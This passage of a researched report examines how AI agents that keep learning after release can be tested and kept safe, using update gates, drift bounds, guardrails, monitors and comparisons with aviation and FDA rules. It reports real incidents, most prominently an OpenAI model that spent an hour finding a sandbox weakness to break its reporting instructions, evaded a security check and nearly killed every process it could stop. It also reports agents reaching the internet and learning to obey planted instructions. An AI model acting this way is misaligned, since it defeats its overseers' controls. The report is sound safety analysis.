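safe updates, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With *Δ* = 1 and *B* = 1, that comes to about 87 out of a million. For a year of updates at Cursor's top rate, it comes to about 21 out of 1,750, even if every proposed update is safe.

These numbers depend heavily on *Δ*. If a better test separated the two curves by four standard deviations instead of one, the limit for the year would rise from 21 to about 1,350. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how well real tests distinguish safe updates from unsafe ones.

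A follow-up, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), tested gates that separated safe and unsafe versions poorly. The agent was a small neural network with 240 weights that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. At each step, the program changed the weights at random, and a gate decided whether to admit the new version. None of the 18 classifier gates met both conditions. One classified all of its training examples correctly but still admitted unsafe versions. Another, which kept retraining on new examples, rejected every version after step 42.

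Most of these gates checked the network's weights, or summaries of them, without running the robot. In three other simulated systems, *Δ* was only 0.06 to 0.09. A suite that runs the agent on many tasks could separate good versions from bad ones much better. Scrivens regards deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour as the closest practical equivalent of a classifier gate, and the theorem applies to them wherever safe and unsafe versions produce overlapping results. But two of the gates in the follow-up admitted no unsafe versions once they could run the full safety evaluation. The evidence against gates that inspect weights is therefore strong, but there is weaker evidence against thorough tests of behaviour.

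The first condition also doesn't account for how often training produces unsafe updates. About 81% of the random changes to the robot's network made it unsafe, but training doesn't change weights at random. If it rarely produces an unsafe update, the real risk is much lower than the sum of the *δ*ₙ.

### Drawing a safe region around a tested version

A gate can avoid the trade-off by proving that an update is safe. Scrivens starts with a version of the robot's network, *θ*₀, that stays at least a distance *m* from every obstacle in a fixed set of test runs. Suppose that changing the weights by some amount can shift the robot's path by at most *L* times that amount. Let

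*r* = *m* / *L*

Any version whose weights are less than *r* away from those of *θ*₀ must also miss every obstacle in those runs, because its path can't shift by as much as *m*. The gate only has to measure the distance between two sets of weights, so it is very fast. It never admits an unsafe update, provided that *L* is right and "safe" means missing every obstacle in those test runs.

For the robot, *m* was 0.326 and *L* was about 45, which gave a radius of 0.0073. The region gate admitted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe, but these changes were about 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. When Scrivens tried the gate on changes of the original size, it admitted none, so much of its advantage came from being tested on easier changes.

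An agent that has to stay in such a small region can't learn much. The follow-up therefore tests the agent again after it has moved some distance and draws a new region around the new version. Over ten regions, a simulated arm improved its average reward by 4.31, from about −12, and the gate admitted no unsafe versions. With obstacles added, the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 in a typical run, and progress almost stopped. In one of five runs, the gate admitted six unsafe versions in 400 checks. The proof rules this out if the estimate of *L* is right, so the estimate was probably too low.

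Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Training changed only a small add-on with 147,456 weights. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice the model's level after training (16.3). All 50 versions sampled inside the region were safe by this standard, and Scrivens estimates that the gate would admit 35.2% of safe updates.

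This shows that GPT-2 could still predict text after small changes to its weights. A model that predicts text well can still help with a cyberattack, so the result is almost no evidence about harmful behaviour. Fifty clean samples are also consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. Scrivens capped the region's radius at 2.53 instead of using the proof's value of about 97, which is the margin divided by the estimated *L*. Eight of 100 versions outside the cap were unsafe. Unless all eight were more than 97 away, the estimate of *L* was too low and the region was safe only because of the cap.

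The follow-up used a more relevant standard on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, during 200 steps of training. The region gate admitted 158 steps by distance alone. Each of the other 42 triggered a new safety test with ten prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the model passed every time. Scrivens then repeated the experiment with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. This time the model failed 20 of 49 tests, and the final version did not count as safe. Scrivens concludes that the method works with any safety test. That is true of the distance check, but the safety of a region depends on the safety of the version at its centre, and the ten-prompt test missed problems that the 50-prompt test found.

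The largest network for which Scrivens could calculate a guaranteed *L* had 17,408 weights. For language models, *L* is an estimate, and calculating a reliable value is an open problem. The theory also covers only gradual changes to continuous weights. It doesn't cover stored memory, where a one-word edit to a note, such as changing "always ask" to "never ask", can reverse what the agent does.

### Gates that admit nothing useful

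A gate can also fail by being too strict. The agent then stays as safe as it was but stops learning, which gives the developer a strong commercial reason to weaken or remove the gate.

Ma and Wu's gate runs the candidate update and an older version on the same fresh tasks. The candidate must beat the current version on the new task by a set amount, and it may do at most five percentage points worse than the reference version on each old task. The developer fixes these margins and the number of tests before looking at any results, much as a medical device maker can agree on planned changes with a regulator in advance.

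Suppose there are three comparisons and the developer accepts a 5% total chance of ever admitting an update that breaks the rules. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for the margin of error, uses only the fact that each paired result lies between −1 and 1, so it allows for a lot of variation even if the two versions behave identically every time. With this formula, showing that an unchanged skill has not become more than five points worse takes 4,229 pairs of runs. Three comparisons with two runs per pair take 25,374 runs. If the developer can do only 20,000, no update will ever pass this gate, however good it is.

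Ma and Wu's alternative counts how often the two versions get different results. If they never do, 117 pairs are enough instead of 4,229.

Their method also limits accumulated risk by dividing the 5% among all future updates. Update *t* gets a share proportional to 1/*t*², so the total never exceeds 5% however long the agent keeps learning. Later updates need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. By update 1,750, an unchanged skill would need 408 pairs. At Cursor's top rate, the three comparisons would take at least 2,450 runs every five hours by the end of the first year, and close to four million over the year. That is expensive but feasible for short tasks.

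Developers can keep admitting updates on a 1/*t*² schedule if they run more tests for each later update, as Ma and Wu's gate does. Under Scrivens's theorem, a classifier gate must stop admitting updates on this kind of schedule, but the theorem assumes that the overlap between safe and unsafe measurements doesn't keep shrinking. The extra tests make the measurements more precise, which reduces the overlap except for updates right at the edge of the tolerance.

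Detecting rare harm this way still takes many tests. A developer can reasonably tolerate a drop of five percentage points in a skill, but not the same increase in how often the agent deletes a customer's files. To rule out an increase of one in a million, even the efficient method needs about six million pairs per comparison for the first update. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava make efficient reassessment a research goal in itself, for agents whose abilities change through learning after deployment.

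Ma and Wu tested several gates on a simple simulated learner that pushes objects and learns through a handful of weights. In each of 32 repetitions, the learner received ten tasks in sequence. The first two set it up and the other eight served as updates, for 256 updates in all. When every gate received the same candidates and up to 2,000 test runs per update, the efficient gate admitted 81 of the 256 updates and the gate based on Hoeffding's inequality admitted none. With 20,000 runs, the efficient gate admitted 229 and the Hoeffding gate still admitted none. With 200 runs, no gate admitted any. None of the admitted updates broke the rules.

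They then let the gates' decisions affect what the learner did next. These are the results with 2,000 test runs per update:

| Method | Updates adopted | Final success rate | Success lost on old tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 0% | 31.4% | 0.0 |
| Training on the new task only, no gate | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 |
| Training on old and new tasks together, no gate | 100% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
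| Hoeffding gate | 0% | 31.4% | 0.0 |
| Efficient gate | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0.0 |

Training on the new task alone wiped out most of the earlier skills, and a gate is meant to block such updates. The best method had no gate, but it produced few bad updates because it mixed old examples into the training. The efficient gate failed to adopt a good update in 60.4% of the rounds in which it could have done so. On these tasks, better training helped more than a better gate. However, the tasks were very simple, and the learner was always given the label of the current task. An assistant's users bring tasks that nobody has labelled, and its developer can't easily mix in examples of every behaviour worth keeping.

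### Wearing out the test suite

Ma and Wu's guarantees require fresh tests for every update. Most developers reuse the same suite because good tests are expensive to write. Each time they choose a version partly for its score, they also select for luck on those tests. Suppose 1,000 versions of an agent would each get 50% of all possible questions right, and the suite has 1,000 questions. The best version will score about 55% by chance. If the developer builds on that version and repeats the process, scores on the suite will rise steadily while the agent's accuracy on all possible questions stays at 50%.

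A pass-or-fail gate reveals less information than a ranking, but over hundreds of updates both select for changes that these particular tests don't catch. Engineers add to this effect when they adjust the reward function after seeing the results.

Test material can also get into the training data directly. Grok 4.5 has an advantage on CursorBench because Cursor accidentally trained it on an earlier copy of the company's code. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the size of the effect is unclear and leaves the benchmark out of the published results. Cursor also used CursorBench as part of the test suite for deciding whether to deploy new checkpoints of Composer, a separate model. A model that has seen the code behind a test can pass the test even after losing the skill it was meant to measure.

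The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, lets a developer use a test suite for longer. The developer divides the tests into a working set, which anyone may study, and a hidden set. When the developer asks for a score, a program compares the results on the two sets. If the results are close, it reports the working-set score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden tests. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden-set score with random noise added and counts the request against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the developer needs new hidden tests.

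This works well for average scores but is less suitable for serious failures. One dangerous action in 1,000 tests may be the most important result in the suite, and the noise could hide it. A developer could let the program handle ability scores and have people read every transcript in which the agent did something dangerous, but that reveals more about the hidden tests.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, treats choosing a new version of an agent as a separate problem from checking that version's answers. A higher benchmark score alone doesn't show that the new version is better in use. To draw that conclusion, Lu requires, among other conditions, a limit on the total chance of choosing wrongly across the whole series of updates. One way to meet these conditions is to compare the versions on fresh tests and make a separately justified allowance for differences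 between the tests and real use.

Repeating a test is a poor substitute for running a new one. Lu proves that if a checker is right at least two thirds of the time, the majority verdict of *N* independent runs is wrong with probability at most *e*^(−*N*/18), which is under 0.4% for 101 runs. But repeated calls to one language-model judge are seldom independent. If the judge tends to accept a certain kind of bad answer, calling it 101 times will only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

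Lu also measured how many fewer attempts a program needs to pass a check when it gets detailed feedback. The program had to repair a small piece of code by trying different combinations of operators. When the checker returned only "wrong", the program took 1,094 attempts on average in the largest setting. When the checker also returned an input on which the code failed, it took about ten. Lu's checker tested every possible input, so code that passed was correct. A safety suite covers only some situations, so the same kind of feedback could help a learning agent pass the suite without becoming safe in other situations. This is a reason to keep the gate's detailed results out of the agent's training data.

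New test cases don't correct for an error in the sandbox that generates them. Ma and Wu built a simple simulator with a known error and searched for the behaviour that scored best in it. After 256 attempts, the simulated success rate was 40.8 percentage points higher than the true one when the search reused the same test cases, and 41.9 points higher when it drew new cases from the simulator each time. When the simulator had no such error, both gaps were below half a point. Deciding whether to release an update to a working agent therefore also requires evidence from outside the sandbox, such as an A/B test on a small group of users, even though some of them may get a bad version.

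## Keeping a test result valid after release

Developers can't run a full test each time an assistant writes itself a note, so after release they rely on a test of an earlier version. That is reasonable only if the assistant can't have changed much since the test, or if someone would notice that it had.

### Limiting how far an agent can move

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay that describes CodeBot, Barez proposes "drift bounds". A released model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, a range in which the old result would stay roughly true. Leaving that range would automatically trigger a new evaluation.

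It is hard to decide what distance to measure. Scrivens's region gate compares two sets of weights, but that doesn't work for stored notes.

A developer could compare behaviour instead. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so the developer can run the tested agent and the changed agent through the same tasks and compare those probabilities. A standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two agents respond identically and grows as they differ. Suppose the tested agent does something in a share *p*₀ of tasks and the changed agent does it in a share *p*. If the changed agent's divergence from the tested one is at most ε per task, then

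*p* ln(*p* / *p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*₀)) ≤ ε

A limit on overall drift, ε, protects common behaviour much better than it protects against rare disasters. With ε = 0.02, something the tested agent did half the time can rise to at most about 60%, but something it did once in a million tasks can rise to almost three times in a thousand, because rare actions contribute very little to the total drift. To stop a one-in-a-million failure from doubling in frequency, ε would have to be below about 0.0000004, which leaves the agent almost no room to learn.

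Apart from research such as Scrivens's, drift bounds remain a proposal. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a cruder limit that doesn't require measuring drift. A company could keep its freely learning agent for internal use and regularly release tested snapshots of it, each replacing the last. Customers would get an agent whose underlying model stays fixed between releases, though the company's own staff would still use the one that keeps changing.

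Limiting updates could also make an agent less capable. The post suggests that bounded, readable updates may be enough for most office work but not for the hardest problems, such as cancer research. It cites Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing new fields, and then building further fields on top of those, would require changes to the weights.

### Update rules that damp differences

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest research on contractive update rules, which make small differences between copies shrink where a chaotic rule would make them grow. A simple version pulls the agent back towards its tested state *z*₀ each time it learns:

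*z*ₜ₊₁ = *z*₀ + *k*(*z*ₜ − *z*₀) + *s*ₜ

Here *s*ₜ is what the agent learns in session *t*, and *k* is a number between 0 and 1. If *k* = 0.9 and two copies start slightly apart but then learn the same things, only 12% of the difference is left after 20 sessions. The rule also limits how far the agent can drift from its tested state. If no single lesson is larger than *s*, that distance can never exceed *s* / (1 − *k*), which is 10*s* when *k* = 0.9. Without the pull back toward the tested state, 1,000 sessions could take the agent 1,000 times as far as one session could.

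This also makes the agent forget what it learns. Less than half of any lesson remains after seven sessions, so a user who corrects the assistant in January will have to correct it again in February. Setting *k* to 0.99 makes lessons last ten times as long but also lets the agent drift ten times as far.

The example assumes that what an agent learns in a session doesn't depend on what it already knows. Real agents read their old notes before writing new ones, so a developer would have to show that the whole learning process is contractive, meaning that copies given the same experiences become more alike. Showing this for current agents is still a research idea. Even then, copies with different users would learn different things.

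### A part that does not learn

Barez also proposes separating an agent into stable components, which hold its safe behaviour, and plastic ones, which learn. Today's language models have no such division. Barez points out that a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights that later learning would change. Liu and colleagues partially attempt such a division inside the model by penalising changes to the features behind refusals, but have so far tried this only on small models.

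The stable part is easier to put outside the model, in a guardrail, which is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the agent's memory goes wrong, the guardrail still applies the same rules. But nobody can list every rule in advance, so the guardrail has to change too.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that learns under tight control. A language model first turns each proposed action into a record with fixed fields, such as the type of data, the recipient and whether anyone authorised the action. Ordinary code then applies the rules, so the same record always gets the same decision. One rule might block any action that sends confidential data to someone outside the organisation.

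When feedback shows that a decision was wrong, a language model proposes a change to the rules. A checking program rejects the change if a rule is malformed or if two rules could give opposite decisions on the same action. When searching for a good change, the system also counts how many earlier correct decisions each candidate would overturn. A new rule takes effect only once enough evidence supports it, and it stops applying if later feedback contradicts it.

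On three benchmarks, this guardrail made better decisions than guardrails that store their safety lessons in plain language, and it kept its advantage when the researchers corrupted some of the feedback. But the comparison covers only actions that one of its active rules applied to. The rules also depend on the language model that fills in the record. If the model labels a confidential file as public, the code will let the file through every time. The approach therefore suits harms that a developer can describe in a few fields, such as data leaks, much better than it suits bad advice or manipulation.

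### Memory that people can read

If an agent stores what it learns as text, its developer can inspect it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that this helps when a malicious user spreads a harmful lesson over many messages that each look innocent. Such a lesson is hard to catch with a filter on incoming messages, but a second filter can check the text the agent retained.

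Readable memory, unlike most of these limits, is already in wide use, and it lets a developer remove one bad lesson and keep the rest. Its main drawback is that text may be a poor way to store some skills, particularly those that are hard to put into words.

Readable notes can also be hard to judge. Nguyen and colleagues point out that plain-language rules can be ambiguous or contradict one another, and that a developer has no direct way to find such conflicts before a model applies the rules. For example, a reviewer could reasonably approve "ask before deleting files" one day and "don't bother the user with routine cleaning" another, without seeing that the agent will have to choose between them.

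### Pausing and rolling back

Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers, which would stop an agent's learning or return it to an earlier state when a monitor can no longer predict the agent well. Returning to an earlier state discards whatever the agent has learned since then, whereas stopping keeps it.

To choose the checkpoint, the developer has to find out when the agent went wrong. If it went wrong once and stayed that way, six rounds of probes are enough to search 64 saved states, because each round halves the range. However, saving many states of an agent with a large memory can take a lot of storage.

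A developer can avoid some rollbacks by delaying the learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes algorithms that hold back an update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on, so the agent never learns from actions the monitor rejected. According to the post, this should reduce the agent's ability only slightly, but the agent must not learn from the monitor's scores, because that would train it to get past the monitor.

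Rolling an agent back to an earlier checkpoint reverses changes to the agent, but not the effects of its actions on anything else. If an agent has sent a confidential file to the wrong person, restoring last week's checkpoint will not bring the file back.

### The case for letting agents learn

All these limits keep an agent close to a version that may be going out of date. Behdin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim whenever an agent still receives feedback on its work and its world is too complex to master before release. They give four reasons why such a world keeps changing for the agent: its own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions shift, people change what they want from it, and situations come up that its training never included. They accept that some agents can stop learning, such as a draughts program that has solved the game.

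Their best commercial example is Lyft, the ride-hailing company. In 2021 it began matching drivers with passengers using an algorithm that kept learning from live results. Every match moves a driver, which changes the next set of choices. The system brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue and let drivers complete millions more rides. Lyft's team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and tested the new system by repeatedly switching between it and the old one in live service. At Cursor, a version of the autocomplete model that had learned from live use made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of them.

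These figures show that learning helps, but they are weak evidence about safety. In a small but more relevant simulation from the same paper, a controller balances a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A fixed controller eventually fails even though it hasn't changed, while one that keeps learning copes with the extra friction. Behdin and colleagues add that a learning agent could adapt to new safety rules without its developer training a new model from scratch.

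The argument is a good reason to reject the idea that freezing an agent makes it safe, but a weaker reason to reject limits on learning. The feedback in these examples measures how well the agent does its job, and Wang and colleagues found that pleasing users can make an agent less safe. Behdin and colleagues themselves tell developers to keep monitoring performance and safety after release and to have a fallback policy ready. They also suggest deliberately disturbing the agent during development, for instance by changing its rewards, to see how well it adapts.

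*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* ends with four possible safety benefits of learning. One is the chance to monitor an agent's memory as well as its actions. A commenter adds that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal more about its values than its answers do, and be harder to fake. Another possible benefit is faster correction, since retraining an agent on a situation it handled badly could be a more robust fix than adding a line to its standing instructions.

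An agent with a detailed memory of its past actions could also explain them better, provided it was honest. Some of today's models lose their written reasoning once they have answered, so they may lack the context to explain later why they did something. The post lists automated safety research as the remaining benefit but doesn't develop it.

None of these benefits has been measured much yet. The gains in monitoring are also largest when people can read the agent's memory, so they are a stronger argument for limited learning than for unlimited learning.

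### Noticing that an agent has changed

A developer who lets an agent change somewhat after testing needs to know when to test it again. The simplest option is to retest on a set date. Counting the agent's experience makes more sense, since one copy may do more work in a week than another does in a year. A developer can also retest after particular events, such as a new tool, a new underlying model or a harmful incident. Barez proposes that evaluators give each result a "validity horizon", which is how long they expect it to hold. Nobody can yet calculate one with much confidence, partly because an agent's behaviour can change suddenly.

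Measured drift can also trigger a full retest, provided the developer allows for false alarms. Suppose an unchanged agent fails 3% of probes on average. By chance, about 1% of unchanged copies will fail eight or more out of 100. If eight failures trigger a full retest, a service with a million copies will retest around 10,000 that have not changed. A second, different set of probes would clear most of them without a full retest.

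The developer can pick a random sample of released instances and probe copies of them with learning switched off. As in a sandbox test, 300 passes with no failures would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But these agents have already learned from real users, so the tester doesn't have to guess what users will teach them.

Rarer problems take longer to find. If one instance in 1,000 has become unsafe and the developer tests 300 a week, each week's sample has about a 26% chance of including an unsafe one, so the average wait is nearly four weeks. Testing 3,000 a week raises that chance to 95%. Regular testing at this scale would be expensive, and users would have to agree to it because an office assistant's copied memories contain people's email.

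When a probe finds a problem, the developer will want to know where it came from. Barez would require detailed logs of what a model has learned in use. For an agent with stored memory, a history of its notes comes close to such a log. When an agent learns by updating its weights, the developer can log the data behind each update, but that doesn't show what the model learned from it.

A developer can also miss an incident in its logs if its search is incomplete. After several incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had AI agents search its old test transcripts for cases where a model had reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a further incident from January 2026. Staff found the set seven months later, in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million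 transcripts.

Barez's most ambitious proposal is to check a model's internal features after every update. If researchers knew which 50 features make the model refuse harmful requests, they could test whether those features were still intact. That would be quicker than trying thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. Barez says the tools to do this don't exist. Current methods describe a model at one moment and cannot reliably follow a feature through a million updates.

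Such a check would also miss much of the harm researchers have measured so far. When Wang and colleagues' agent learned to obey documents through its skills, its weights never changed, so whatever made it refuse was presumably still there. The new notes led it to a different answer. To catch this, testers would have to run the check while the agent was reading its own memory.

Barez's remaining idea is continuous certification, in which regulators would monitor a model's behavior live instead of approving it once. In January 2026 Barez described drift bounds, update logs, separate components and continuous certification as not fully developed. Researchers have since produced partial versions of separate components and of drift bounds for weights. Continuous certification and internal checks across updates remain proposals.

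### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is the most detailed public account of a company noticing a problem and acting on it. It concerns a general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The failures came from long operation, and OpenAI doesn't attribute them to changes in the model's weights during use. The case is therefore evidence about problems that short tests miss and developers discover late, not about continual learning.

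OpenAI first let a limited number of its own staff use the model under monitoring. The existing tests had not revealed how persistent it was. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around the block. In one exercise, OpenAI told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat, while the exercise's public instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model followed the public instructions, after spending about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that let it do so. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private solutions and evaded a security check that had stopped its first attempt. Each step could look acceptable even though the sequence as a whole was not.

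OpenAI then paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It had also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and training to address this kept the model within its instructions for longer. A new monitor follows the whole session instead of checking one action at a time. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users better ways to see what the model was doing.

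Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if the command had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

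The decisions look sensible, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. But the replay is weaker evidence than the later weeks of use, because it reused situations that had prompted the new safeguards. It could show that the safeguards worked on known failures, but not that they would work on unexpected ones. OpenAI also gives no detection rates and notes that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay.

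Pausing the model could not undo what it had already done. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one produced by an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The method was a harmless way to train a small language model better, but a harmful method could have spread just as easily.

### What developers' policies require

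OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, allows risk assessment after release, using evidence from monitoring and investigations of serious incidents. The wording, that assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, permits this but does not require it. OpenAI (2026) still calls its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach. OpenAI uses that framework to track new abilities that could cause severe harm.

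Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. An earlier version of the policy called for new tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Cursor's Composer, at its fastest pace, would go through more than 400 versions in three months.

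Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assessed Claude Mythos Preview, warns that its findings don't automatically apply to similar later models, because alignment depends heavily on the details of training. The company says it will probably repeat the analysis for any new training run that could change the conclusion. The update also considers changes during use, such as staff running the model in new surrounding software that brings out behaviour nobody has seen. To catch misaligned aims spreading between instances, Anthropic relies partly on staff noticing the readable text that carries them. The update argues that if such text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, a member of staff would probably come across it. That argument would be much weaker for agents that shared what they learned through their weights.

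According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August report added a formal review before a new model goes into internal use. This matters because internal use can be extensive, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff rely heavily on an unreleased system called Model 2. The review is short, consists mostly of discussion among senior people, and draws mainly on evidence from older checkpoints. A pass can therefore be out of date on the first day of use, even if the model learns nothing afterwards. Anthropic began with limited use of Model 2 in places where it had better controls.

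Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic uses automated monitors to read a large share of its models' internal sessions, and that people review about 50 a week. A second filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

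These rules tie a new assessment to a date, a new model or training run, or evidence from monitoring and incidents. None limits how much a released agent may learn before it is tested again. Developers could add such a limit fairly easily for agents with stored memory, for example by testing a random sample of instances after every 1,000 tasks.

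## How people, medical devices and aircraft are tested when they change

Airline pilots learn from every flight, and regulators require airlines to keep testing them. In the United States, a captain must pass a proficiency check at least once a year and must have had either a check or simulator training in the past six months. European airlines usually check their pilots every six months. Regulators also approve alternative programmes with their own schedules.

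The check normally takes place in a flight simulator, a sandbox where pilots can practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage in the air. The pilot has to handle an engine failure during take-off, abandon a take-off, land using instruments and break off an approach. A pilot who fails can train and try again but can't fly passengers until the examiner is satisfied. US captains also have a yearly line check, in which an examiner watches them fly an ordinary route.

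### What a simulator check can predict

Simulator practice carries over to real aircraft. The meta-analysis *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (Hays, Jacobs and colleagues, 1992) found that jet pilots who trained in both simulators and aircraft consistently did better than those who trained only in aircraft. This is evidence about training, and it is harder to establish whether a better check result predicts safer flying, because most working pilots pass and very few ever have an accident.

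Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. When an emergency arose as it had in training, the pilots mostly responded well and in much the same way. When it came as a surprise, their responses were worse and varied much more. The familiar exercises made the pilots look better prepared than they were, even though they weren't hiding anything. A fixed set of probes could mislead the testers of a learning agent in the same way.

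A skill test also reveals little about intentions. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately crashed the plane in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had passed his checks, and his examiners had thought well of his flying. European rules now require a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for an airline.

### Why occasional tests work for people

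Testing people occasionally would be of little use if their characters changed as quickly as some agents' behaviour does. Psychologists measure how stable personality is by giving people the same test twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 if the first score doesn't help to predict the second.

*The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 such correlations from 152 studies. For tests about seven years apart, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. A larger meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn, Schwaba and colleagues, 2022), found that stability levels off earlier, in young adulthood.

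Even a correlation of 0.74 allows a lot of movement at the extremes. If scores follow a bell curve, about 96% of people in the most conscientious tenth will still score above average seven years later, but only about half will still be in the top tenth. Some of this movement is measurement error. The correlation also doesn't reflect changes that everyone goes through together, and all copies of an agent that learns centrally change together.

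Agents can change much faster than people. Wang and colleagues' agent became far more likely to follow planted instructions after 12 conversations, and Cursor's Composer could go through hundreds of versions in the time between a pilot's checks.

Examiners also have long experience with similar people. Airlines know from decades of records how pilots with a given training usually perform, but nobody has such records for an agent built on a model that is a few months old. Developers can partly make up for this by running many copies of the agent through simulated histories, which airlines can't do because a trainee can't be copied.

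Agents are easier to check repeatedly than people. A pilot remembers every check, but a tester can probe a copy of an agent and then discard it, so the original agent has no memory of the test. Pilots are checked twice a year, and agents can be checked far more often.

Liability carries over less well to AI agents. A careless captain can lose their licence, their career and, in a crash, their life. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, so liability has to fall on the people who build and maintain it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* takes this position unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere, and warns that describing AI as if it were human blurs who is responsible. Liability gives a company a reason to test its agent well, but it doesn't restrain the agent itself.

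The most important difference between pilots and AI agents may be how many people one failure can affect. A captain who picks up a bad habit endangers one flight at a time, and society can tolerate a small failure rate among pilots partly because they don't all fail at once. A bad lesson in one user's stored memory is similarly contained, but one in a centrally trained checkpoint can affect everyone who uses that checkpoint.

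### Planning a medical device's changes in advance

Medical devices are a closer comparison, because a maker can retrain a device's software after it goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application.

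The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts for such a plan, which the 2025 version keeps:

- **Description of modifications:** what the maker will change and how often, whether the software makes the changes automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve to pass.
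- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

The changes must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The FDA also asks how the maker will monitor updated devices and whether it has a plan to roll back updates.

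One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original version's.

Suppose retraining also lets the software predict instability before it begins. The plan includes no method for testing such predictions, so the maker needs a new authorisation to offer them, even though they are an improvement. In another example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard to judge the results. It also needs a new authorisation, because the FDA approves the testing protocol along with the change, and the maker didn't follow that protocol.

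In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff confirmed that a plan can cover devices that learn continuously. They encouraged makers to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying, and suggested setting limits on what such updates can change.

In practice, few if any authorised devices seem to learn in use. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that by June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and that marketed devices are generally locked, meaning their algorithms don't change in use.

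Other regulators give makers less freedom to change a device. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China doesn't allow a medical device to learn in use. If a maker retrains one on new data and its performance changes significantly, the regulator must review it again. EU device law has no explicit provision for approving self-learning algorithms, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that this may lead makers to freeze the algorithms.

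### When neither version is safe

A change plan still needs rules for deciding when to update a device and when to return to an earlier version. Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither US nor EU regulators specify these rules in detail. Each time a maker retrains a model, their system, AEGIS, decides separately whether to approve the new version and whether to raise an alarm about the one already in use.

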